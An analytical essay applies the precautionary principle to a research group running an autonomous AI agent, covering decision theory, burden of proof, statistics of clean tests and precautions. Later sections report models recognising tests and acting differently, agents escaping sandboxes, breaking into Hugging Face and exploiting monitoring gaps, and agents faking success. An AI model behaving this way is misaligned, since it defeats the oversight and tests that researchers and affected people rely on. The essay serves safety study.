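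Steel points out that requiring harms to meet a minimum standard of plausibility, as some defenders do, does not remove the contradiction. If the agent were checking drug doses for the hospital itself, running it and delaying it might both plausibly kill patients, so both harms would meet the standard. The consistency test then excludes the versions of the principle that contradict themselves, and the group must look for another precaution, such as having a pharmacist check every dose.

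Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel rejects this as a defence of regulation, because a government that restricts an activity is also acting and may cause harm. The reply seems stronger for researchers deciding about their own work, because running an agent affects people outside the laboratory, while waiting mostly leaves them as they were. Waiting is still open to criticism if someone was depending on the result.

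Sunstein also dismissed the weak version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, as trivial because everyone already accepts it. But the British officials who found the evidence on asbestos insufficient in 1911 and 1917 evidently didn't act on it. Steel adds that even the weak version rules out decision rules that people can't use until the uncertainty is gone. A group follows such a rule if it won't consider a harm until it has a reliable probability for it.

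### The harm done by delay

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm described a "paradox of precaution" in 2002. The principle requires people to delay a risky new practice to prevent harm. But delay also does harm, for example to patients who die before a treatment arrives, so the principle seems to require people not to apply it. Harris and Holm added that uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one. People who followed the principle would have stopped at that point, and nobody would have gathered the data to show whether the worry was justified.

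The common reply is that Harris and Holm chose an unusually strict version of the principle. They combined the strongest parts of the Rio and Wingspread wordings into a duty to take measures that remove any possibility of harm, such as a ban, even when the harm is unlikely. The Rio wording mentions only cost-effective measures, and the COMEST wording allows people to either reduce a harm or avoid it.

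If researchers can take precautions short of stopping, they can continue their work despite early doubts. Growing a few modified plants in a laboratory risks much less than planting a thousand hectares of them, and it provides evidence about whether to plant more. The same reasoning supports running the agent in stages. This approach works less well when the full harm might occur in the first small trial, as with the release of a contagious virus.

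Harris and Holm were right that delay can do harm. NENT agrees, noting in its 2019 statement on AI that *not* developing a technology also has uncertain consequences. The decision table leaves this out by giving deferral 10 points in both columns. Suppose that a less careful laboratory might publish the same method first, and that this would lower the payoff of deferral to −30 if the hazard is real. The worst outcomes would then be −1000, −20 (stages) and −30 (deferral), so even maximin would favour stages. Some people who recommend waiting may simply have overlooked what could happen in the meantime.

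In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that precautionary rules would slow the development and use of AI, harming economic growth and social welfare. They wanted governments to start by assuming that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, and to add safeguards where these prove necessary.

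This is a good argument about much of AI, such as a program that sorts photographs. On the payoffs in the table, expected value also favours running now if the hazard is unlikely enough. But Castro and McLaughlin start from an assumption about innovations in general, and the precautionary principle is for the exceptions. They cannot simply presume that the harm from an autonomous agent would be modest and reversible, because that is the point in dispute. They were also writing mainly about government regulation, which is less precise than a research group's own decision to work in stages.

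### Peterson's incoherence result

Peterson made a more technical objection in 2006. He stated the principle precisely and proved that it conflicts with other reasonable rules for making decisions. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) restates and extends the result.

Under Peterson's first version of the principle, people should prefer whichever option is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, and should regard two options as equally good if they are equally likely to lead to one. He also assumes that, other things being equal, an option is better if its bad outcomes are less likely.

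An example shows the conflict. Suppose the group can run its agent in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disrupting the hospital. Method A has a 69 per cent chance of wasting the computing budget and a 30 per cent chance of good results. Method B has a 30 per cent chance of wasting the budget and a 69 per cent chance of good results. The methods are equally good under the principle's second clause because they have the same chance of catastrophe, but B is clearly better because it is more likely to produce good results.

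The natural repair is to drop the second clause, so that other considerations can break a tie. Stewart grants that a supporter of precaution might want to do this. But Peterson also has a result for a version without that clause. It uses an "Archimedean" condition, which means, roughly, that changes in ordinary outcomes can balance a small enough change in the chance of a catastrophe. A person who always puts the lower chance of catastrophe first cannot accept such a balance, and would have to defer the project even if working in stages were more dangerous by only one chance in a billion.

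Randall answered that Peterson assumes people can list and rank all the outcomes and compare their likelihoods, whereas the principle is for cases where they cannot. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that some outcomes have no common measure of value. In response to both, Stewart proves results similar to Peterson's without assuming that people can compare every pair of likelihoods or rank every pair of options. He also doubts that anyone can apply the principle usefully without at least a rough list of outcomes. That seems right, since even the group's plain-language table is such a list.

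Uncertainty therefore does not make the strict principle defensible. But that principle requires minimising the chance of catastrophe before considering anything else, whereas COMEST called for action in proportion to the harm. Still, if defenders of proportionality accept that a small enough increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be worth it, they should be willing to say roughly how small.

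### The record of false alarms

How often precaution leads to a false alarm is a separate question from how much harm a false alarm would do. The European Environment Agency first looked into how often this happens for the 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies of hazards. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precautionary action had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 alleged false alarms.

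A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases reviewed qualified. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. In the rest, authorities had never regulated the activity, critics had looked at only one of its possible harms, or the regulation had replaced one risk with another.

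The four cases were a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in the United States in case a crop disease returned, which it did not; US warning labels on the sweetener saccharin; limits on treating food with radiation; and the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu. The harm was mainly economic, but the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths.

The swine flu decision was defensible when officials made it. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had fallen ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one had died. New strains had always led to major epidemics. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time it became clear that no epidemic was coming. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger.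 According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. Some members apparently considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long.

That episode shows the danger of considering only full action or none. It does not clearly support storing vaccine, because in 1957 the epidemic arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that critics of precaution have often chosen poor examples. Finding four false positives among 88 cases doesn't show how often precautionary regulation goes wrong, because the cases come from a list of complaints rather than a sample of regulations. The strict definition of a false positive also keeps the number low. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, false positives would make up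 more than a third of the list.

The comparison with missed warnings has a similar weakness. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee counts only five examples of precautionary action among the agency's 34 case studies. But the agency assembled most of those studies to show what happens when people ignore early warnings.

There are further reasons to doubt that the record applies to AI. Most of the cases concern chemicals, food, disease or radiation, where the hazard stays much the same while scientists study it. AI models change within months, so evidence that one model is harmless may be of little use in judging the next. Some warnings about AI could hardly ever qualify as false alarms under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because experience with today's systems could not give high confidence that people will never lose control of later ones. Their count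 also leaves out precautions that no government ordered, so it would miss the loss if the university group abandoned a harmless project.

None of this shows that false alarms about AI will be common. Gee argues that the principle matters most where people know little compared with what they don't know, as with emerging technologies. This lack of knowledge is a reason to take precautions early, but also to expect that more of them will prove unnecessary, and so to prefer precautions that place little burden on research and are easy to undo.

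### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread statement put the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. Shifting the burden changes which side has to meet a given standard of evidence, and therefore which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. Many critics have read the statement as a demand for absolute proof of safety, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that is a misconception.

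The group's range of 0.5 to 10 per cent is inconclusive in this sense. If a critic must show that the probability of the hazard is above 2 per cent, the critic fails and the group runs its agent now. On the same facts, the group has to work in stages if it must show that the probability is below 2 per cent, because it cannot show that either.

The burden of proof affects how much people learn about a system's risks. If developers may proceed until someone proves harm, they have a reason not to look hard for it, because any evidence they find is likely to cause them problems. Requiring them to show safety first gives them a reason to do the studies. They also usually know the system best and have the access needed to test it.

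The European Commission notes that many countries treat some products, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, as hazardous until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It refused to make this a general rule and preferred to decide case by case. It also noted that authorities may, in exceptional cases, allow an unapproved substance to be used for tests. Without some such exception, requiring manufacturers to show that a product is safe would prevent the research that could show it.

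The decision then depends on how strong the evidence of safety must be. Hansen and Tickner report that by 2013 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans", because it required strong evidence that a substance does not cause cancer. The research group would probably never run its agent if it had to meet a comparable standard.

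Even the apparently more modest standard based on the decision table is hard to meet by testing alone. If each run had a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance of 149 runs without incident would be slightly less than 5 per cent. So 149 clean runs would give the group fair grounds for thinking that the chance per run is below 2 per cent. But to keep the chance below 2 per cent across a project of ten runs, the chance per run must be below about 0.2 per cent, and the group would need nearly 1,500 clean runs to show that. At three days each, they would take over 12 years of computer time for a single agent. The test runs would also have to resemble the real ones, and the group can't run an untested agent near a hospital to find out what it does.

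The group has a better chance of proving something narrower than that the agent is harmless. It could show that during the first stage the agent has no network connection to any outside system, that it holds no passwords for one, and that someone will stop it if it behaves unexpectedly. An engineer from outside the group can check each of these claims. A structured argument of this kind, with its evidence, is called a safety case. It holds only for the setting it describes, so the group has to make a new one before connecting the agent to the internet.

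The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposed sharing the burden of proof, so that people who want to restrict an activity must offer some evidence of serious harm, and its proponents must supply information about the activity before they go ahead. This suits a university fairly well. The colleague who reviews the plan has to describe a plausible way the agent could cause harm, and the group then has to show that its precautions would prevent it. A bare feeling that the agent might do something terrible is not enough to hold up the project. If the reviewer describes a plausible route to harm and the group has no answer, the group should not run the agent on the open network, though it may still be able to justify a smaller experiment.

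## Contributing knowledge about the risk

If a reviewer describes a plausible way for the agent to reach a hospital server, the group needs evidence to respond, and often nobody has gathered it yet. Gathering that evidence is part of the duty to contribute relevant knowledge under NENT's guideline 10.

Knowledge is relevant if it could change what someone does about the harm. For an AI group, that means finding out which harms are possible, how and under what conditions each would occur, how often, and what would reduce it. For example, the group could leave a password in a shared folder inside a closed test environment and see whether an agent trying to reproduce a paper uses it. It could then check whether this happens more often when the paper cannot be reproduced, count the runs in which it happens, and test whether a clear instruction prevents it.

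Researchers can also answer the wrong question accurately. A group that measures how often its agent reproduces a paper correctly learns very little about whether the agent stays off other people's servers. This mistake is easy to make because AI researchers are used to measuring success rates.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Strand and Oughton distinguish uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which further study can partly remove, from natural variability, which it usually cannot. For example, an agent given the same task twice may behave well once and badly once. More runs would give the group a better estimate of how often it behaves badly, but would not make the next run any more predictable.

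Measurement uncertainty comes from errors in the data. For example, if the group counts unauthorised logins with a program that searches the agent's records, the program may miss logins the agent made through other software. Reading a sample of the records by hand would give a rough estimate of how many it misses.

Model uncertainty comes from simplified mathematics. Suppose the group has tested the agent for only an hour at a time, and it left its authorised scope in 1 per cent of runs. If the risk is the same in every hour, the chance that it will leave its scope during a three-day run is about 51 per cent. If it leaves its scope only when it misunderstands the task at the start, the chance is still 1 per cent. Strand and Oughton write that researchers usually assess this kind of uncertainty by comparing models with each other and with observations. Ten three-day runs in which the agent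 stayed within its scope would practically rule out the first model, while another thousand one-hour runs would not help to choose between the two models.

Scenario uncertainty concerns the system's surroundings, now and later. The hospital may move its servers to another network, or someone may run a hundred copies of the agent where the group ran one. Researchers usually assess several scenarios separately.

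Conceptual uncertainty is doubt about whether researchers have the right picture of a system's parts and how they connect. Strand and Oughton describe shallow lakes that turn murky when too many nutrients flow in. The water normally stays murky even after nutrient levels fall, because the lake has settled into a different stable state. Someone who pictured a simple cause and effect would expect it to clear. OpenAI's picture of its July tests was wrong in a comparable way, because it did not expect its agents to exchange messages. Thousands of tests on single agents could not have revealed what the agents would do together.

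A group cannot study everything, so it helps to know which unknown matters most. Suppose the hospital harm requires three steps: the agent leaves its scope (5 to 20 per cent), finds a working password (1 to 50 per cent) and disrupts the server after logging in (10 to 30 per cent). The group can give only a range for the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the lowest figures gives a 0.005 per cent chance of harm by this route, and multiplying the highest gives 3 per cent. The password step has by far the widest range. If a search of the shared folders showed that its chance was 1 per cent, the highest figure for the whole route would fall to 0.06 per cent. The group might therefore learn more about the risk from an afternoon's search than from months of research into why agents leave their scope. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis.

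### Finding out early

In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because early technologies keep changing and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into economic and social life.

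The university group can change almost anything about its agent while the agent is still only a plan. Once the group has published the training method, other people can use it, and nobody can withdraw it. Studying the harm is therefore most useful before publication, even though there is least to observe then.

In its 2019 statement on AI, NENT names the Collingridge dilemma and reports the usual reply from work on responsible research and innovation, which is that researchers should take responsibility early, anticipate possible consequences and prepare ways to mitigate them. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that anticipation in this literature means exploring possibilities and does not require predicting which of them will happen. This answers the obvious objection that researchers would need exactly the knowledge that, according to the dilemma, nobody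 has. The group has to think of several ways its agent might cause harm and find out which of them it can already test, but it does not have to forecast how people will use agents in ten years.

Collingridge put his hopes in decisions that people could later correct, rather than in better prediction. He recommended keeping several technical options open so that nobody came to depend on one. Genus and Stirling add that people may be able to avoid big mistakes by drawing on similar decisions, even before they know how the new technology works. A system of many small units also leaves more options than one with a few large ones. For the group, this favours a series of short experiments over one long one, and work on a supervised version of the agent alongside the unsupervised one.

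Genus and Stirling also warn that responsible innovation can be limited to deciding how to carry out a plan already chosen. For example, a group can spend a year studying how to make an agent safer when it runs unsupervised for days, and never ask whether an agent that checks in every evening would do the work just as well.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an unusually early warning about mirror life in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of some 300 pages. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in living things are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. But they argued that such a bacterium might evade much of the immune defences of people, animals and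 plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it spread, people might be unable to stop it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be so dangerous.

Some of the authors had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that line of research. Immunologists, ecologists and others supplied knowledge that those researchers lacked. The warning led to further meetings, beginning with a conference in Paris in June 2025, where scientists discussed which research should stop and which was safe enough to continue.

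The scientists could do this without a mirror bacterium to study because they knew a good deal about immune systems and how molecules fit together. They explained how the harm could happen, under what conditions, and how to prevent it, but they did not estimate how often it would happen. AI researchers would find their example harder to follow in some respects. Few people stood to lose much by giving up mirror bacteria because there was little money in them, while companies already sell AI agents. AI researchers also have no equally settled theory for predicting how a new model will behave, so they depend more on tests.

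### What a clean result shows

If the group runs its agent 300 times in a closed environment and the agent never leaves its scope, the group can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The same reasoning made 149 clean runs fair evidence of a rate below 2 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a convenient approximation of this upper limit. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 later runs would still be about 63 per cent.

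The clean runs therefore make a high failure rate unlikely, but they don't rule out a low one. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be about 1 in 5 million. If it were 0.5 per cent, the chance would be 22 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the group gave its agent the same ten papers thirty times each, and the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the paper, the group would effectively have only ten results, and the failure rate on new papers could be as high as 26 per cent. Runs are also not independent if the agents can leave messages for one another.

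Scientific convention adds to the problem because it mainly guards against false positives. Researchers commonly claim an effect only if data like theirs would arise less than 5 per cent of the time without one, but they often plan studies with a 20 per cent chance of missing an effect of the size they are looking for. This makes sense if the main danger is publishing false discoveries, but missing a serious harm may be much worse than raising a false alarm. According to the European Environment Agency, some opposition to precaution comes from scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

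The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this kind of value judgement. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

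One reply to Rudner is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. That helps, but the philosopher Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists make similar judgements earlier, for example when a pathologist has to decide whether a borderline tissue sample shows a tumour. The group would face the same problem if, in three of its 300 runs, the agent tried a password on a locked folder in its own test environment. The upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 per cent if the group counted these runs as harmless, and about 2.6 per cent if it counted them as failures.

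Researchers should not lower their standards to find the harm they fear. They can instead report how large an effect their study could have missed, describe the borderline cases, and give the result with and without them. This gives decision-makers early warnings that would be lost if researchers reported only what is certain, without misleading them about the uncertainty.

### A trial that found no significant difference

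A study of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology shows how much uncertainty can remain after a null result. The worry is that chatbots could give people with little training the skills to make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

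The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The slightly lower rate with AI was not statistically significant.

The trial could detect only a very large effect, so its result does not show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected and there were only nine successes in all. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Even a tripling of the odds would have gone undetected about a quarter of the time.

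Other results from the trial favoured AI. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69 against 55 per cent), though none of these differences was significant among all participants. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

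That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and help that multiplies a beginner's chances by as much as 2.6. The upper end is useful because it is evidence against the idea that these models made beginners many times more successful. It warrants some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. Whether a factor of 2.6 is reassuring depends on how bad the harm would be and how many people might attempt it, and no trial of this kind can settle those questions.

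The result also covers only models from the summer of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. A group that cites the trial in 2026 as evidence that AI is harmless in the laboratory would be mistaken about both its statistical power and the models it covers.

### Models that recognise a test

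Statistical limits apply to tests of anything. Tests of AI models have a further problem, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. If the group's agent does this, the 300 clean runs are evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

To measure this ability, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 records of AI models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

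These figures measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues chose the questions that best brought out the ability in each model, and did not measure whether models consider the matter unprompted or act on it. They also found that the source of the real records affected the scores. All the models tended to judge conversations with Anthropic's Claude more realistic than conversations with other systems. Someone who compared two models without correcting for this could rank them wrongly.

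In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how well 37 open models could tell tests from real requests. Anyone can download these models, and a university group might well use them. Twenty-four did better than chance, but the best scored only 0.714, and the smallest could hardly tell the difference. Some models that seemed good at detecting tests had only learned what test questions look like. When the researchers put real requests into a test format, these models took them for tests, and their scores fell to about the level of guessing.

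Nayan and colleagues also checked whether such cues change behaviour. They gave 35 models harmful requests, sometimes adding that a grader would assess the answer. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests and 13 per cent of those that mentioned a grader. This suggests that an obvious test can make a model look safer than it is. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance further, to 12 per cent, which does not fit the idea that models behave well only when someone is watching. The effects varied a lot between models, and most were too small to be significant. A cruder method, which measured compliance by searching the answers for keywords, missed nearly all of these effects.

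Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. If the group's agent breaks into a simulated hospital, someone could defend it by arguing that it had correctly identified the hospital as simulated. That defence is weak unless the group has some reason to trust the agent to distinguish real hospitals from simulated ones.

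The group can run the same task in two settings that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the agent behaves the same way in both, the clean runs deserve more weight, although the agent may have recognised both as tests. If it behaves differently, the group has reason to doubt its earlier results.

### What a test is worth

Tests take time, so the group needs a way to decide whether one is worth running. It can use the decision table from the previous section, in which running the agent now is worth 100 points if there is no hazard and −1000 if there is, working in stages with containment is worth 80 or −20, and deferring is worth 10 either way. If the group puts the probability of the hazard at 5 per cent, the expected values are 45 for running now, 75 for working in stages and 10 for deferring, so without further information the group would work in stages.

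A perfect test would tell the group whether the hazard exists. In the 95 per cent of cases without a hazard, the group would run now and get 100 points. In the other 5 per cent, it would defer and get 10. The expected value is 95.5, which is 20.5 more than the group can get without the test. No study of this hazard can be worth more than 20.5 points to the group, so it should not put more than that into one.

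Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one detects 80 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is no hazard.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of the hazard given this result | Best option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 13.5% | 29.6% | Run in stages | 50.4 |
| Pass | 86.5% | 1.2% | Run now | 87.3 |

Real hazards trigger an alarm in 4 per cent of all cases (80 per cent of 5), and false alarms occur in another 9.5 per cent (10 per cent of 95). Real hazards therefore account for 4 out of every 13.5 alarms, or 29.6 per cent. The test misses a hazard in 1 per cent of cases and correctly gives a pass in 85.5 per cent, so the probability of a hazard after a pass is about 1.2 per cent. Weighting the two expected values by how often each result occurs gives 82.3, so the test is worth 7.3 points.

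If the test raises an alarm, the group works in stages, as it would have done without the test. The whole gain comes from cases where the agent passes, because the group can then drop the containment and save time. But in 1 per cent of all cases, the test misses a real hazard and the group runs a dangerous agent on the open network. Without the test, it would have kept that agent contained. Hansson's objection applies again, because the researchers gain the 7.3 points while the patients bear the added risk.

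Whether 1.2 per cent is acceptable after a pass depends on the harm. Few people would object if the agent might crash the group's own server, but a death caused by delayed treatment is irreversible, and no later saving of research time makes up for it. The −1000 may already include this, but then the answer depends heavily on an invented figure. Changing it to −10,000 would lower the threshold for working in stages to 0.2 per cent. The group would then do the same thing whether the test gave a pass or an alarm, so the test would not help with this decision. A test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 97 per cent of hazards to bring the probability after a pass below 0.2 per cent.

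Dropping containment after a pass seems hard to justify when the harm is irreversible and the loss from containment is only 20 points. The group could still use a pass as a reason to go on to the next stage.

The test catches fewer hazards if the agent recognises it and behaves well for that reason. Once the test catches less than about 65 per cent of hazards, a pass leaves the probability of a hazard above 2 per cent, and the test has no value even on the original payoffs. The group might not notice, because the agent passes more often when it recognises the test, and more passes look like good news.

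Strand and Oughton point out that further research cannot remove all uncertainty, and that some decisions cannot wait for it. The calculation helps with both problems because the group can use it to identify the studies that could change the decision and skip the others.

### Obstacles to learning about AI risk

Outside researchers can examine an AI model only as far as its developer allows. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to require only ordinary paid access to a model. Studying a model's internal workings requires access to them, so Nayan and colleagues did most of that part of their research on two small open models. The most detailed public knowledge may therefore concern models less capable of serious harm.

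Testing a model through a standard account can mislead researchers. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. A group with standard accounts might have measured how well the filters worked and mistaken this for the model's abilities.

Secrecy limits what others can learn from developers' own tests. In its 2019 statement, NENT warned that much AI research might escape the usual transparency requirements because companies want to protect a competitive advantage. Its 2024 guidelines allow limits on publication if they are ethically responsible, clearly justified and agreed between the parties. Competition seems a poor justification for withholding the number of test runs behind a reported incident, because outsiders need that number and it reveals little about how a model works.

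Good studies are also expensive. Hong and colleagues paid their participants for up to 39 four-hour sessions and still ended up with too few successes. Smaller groups will mostly run smaller studies, which miss more harms, and readers may then mistake the null results for reassurance. Funders can also have an interest in the result. Two funders of the laboratory trial each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and stated that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. NENT requires this kind of openness about funding, which lets readers look for bias but cannot assure them that there is none.

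Developers who test their own systems may accept a clean result too easily, and so may the university group, since a failure would delay its paper. The group can borrow some protections from the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started, and the people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the standard for success on one task before they knew which participants were in which group, and they reported the change. Before the first run, the university group could likewise write down what counts as leaving the authorised scope. It could also ask someone from another department to classify the borderline records without knowing which version of the agent produced them.

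## Taking precautions within a research project

The group has written down what counts as leaving the authorised scope. It still has to decide how to keep the agent within that scope, and what to do if those measures fail.

### Harm before there is a product

Developers have tended to treat release as the moment when an AI model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the risks of released models and, only in some cases, of models the company uses internally. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Most of them were copies of a model that the company had not intended to release.

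Training can cause harm because a model must act to learn. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries actions, often by writing and running code, and a scoring program rewards the ones that work. At that stage, nobody knows exactly what the model has learned to do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on closed environments and monitoring during training because alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend, is less certain then.

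Testing adds its own danger because testers find a model's limits by giving it hard or hazardous tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it met a restriction in its test environment and sometimes looked for a way out. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

A model can also be dangerous when it isn't running. Once it is trained, a thief can copy its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, even if the developer never planned to release them.

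### A narrower task or less autonomy

The easiest precaution is to give the agent less to do on its own. The group could limit it to papers whose data and code are already at hand, or have it report every evening and wait for permission to continue. In a three-day run, an evening check cuts the longest time a mistake can go unnoticed from 72 hours to 24. The check takes up part of someone's day and makes the project less of a test of unsupervised work.

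Restricting what the agent can access is safer than relying on instructions to limit what it does. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to attack one specified weakness, but hundreds of them went further. Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, because a person who has approved fifty harmless steps may well approve the next one without reading it.

Rewarding the agent only for success gives it a known incentive to fake success. The group can remove that incentive with almost no extra work by also giving full marks for showing that a paper cannot be reproduced. The agent might then give up too easily, so someone would have to check a sample of the papers it reports as irreproducible.

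### Isolation and monitoring

Isolation limits what an agent can affect when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after July the company began running model-written code in stronger sandboxes, which are closed environments cut off from the rest of the machine. The company also arranged its networks so that taking over one service should not give an agent access to the internet or other internal systems. By November OpenAI was training its most capable models without live internet access.

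OpenAI said these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A university group would mainly face inconvenience. Its agent could not look anything up, so the researchers would have to copy every paper, dataset and piece of software it needed into the sandbox beforehand.

Isolation fails through connections that nobody noticed or thought important. In the autumn, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its strengthened environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services to escape from sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the flaws, but a group that can't afford such testers should assume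 that its own sandbox has flaws it hasn't found.

Researchers also need monitoring in case isolation fails. At OpenAI, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but an agent may still have about an hour before anyone stops it.

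OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored, though this varies a good deal. At that rate, a budget for 100 unmonitored runs would cover about 83 monitored ones.

Monitoring also has gaps. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

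Isolating an agent and monitoring it is safer than doing only one, but the added benefit is smaller if the two safeguards tend to fail together. If isolation fails in 10 per cent of dangerous cases and monitoring misses 10 per cent, both fail in 1 per cent of cases, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent that can escape a sandbox is probably better than average at avoiding detection. If monitoring misses half of the agents that escape, both safeguards fail in 5 per cent of cases.

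### Small steps with stopping rules

A research group that works in stages gives an agent more time or access only after it has behaved well with less. This limits the damage from unexpected behavior. Staging works badly if the stages differ in kind, since an agent may behave well for an hour only because it has not yet run out of honest ways to do the task.

A stopping rule is a condition under which researchers end a run, whatever it has produced so far. They should write the rule before the run starts, because they will want to continue a run that looks promising. "Stop if the agent uses a password that nobody gave it" is a better rule than "Stop if the agent behaves unexpectedly", because it leaves much less to the judgment of people who want the result.

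Strict rules can stop runs unnecessarily. If harmless events have a 0.5 per cent chance per hour of setting off an alarm, false alarms will end about 30 per cent of three-day runs. The group will then be tempted to loosen the rule in the middle of the project. It would do better to measure the false alarm rate during the short runs and adjust the rule between stages, with the reviewer's agreement.

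A small laboratory can start from a template that METR has published for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. The template separates the measures these developers need now from the more demanding ones they need if their models cross certain thresholds, including an early warning protocol and provisions for halting development.

### Independent review

Reviewers can catch what the group has stopped noticing. NENT requires reviewers to consider whether they should assess the work of people they directly cooperate or compete with, and to acknowledge the limits of their own expertise. The group probably needs two reviewers, since a colleague from the next office may well work too closely with the group, and an ethicist who has never run a server may lack the technical expertise.

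Ordinary ethics committees often have no role in deciding what precautions an AI project should take. In the United States, institutional review boards approve research on human participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project in which an AI agent reproduces research papers has no human participants, so a board might never review it.

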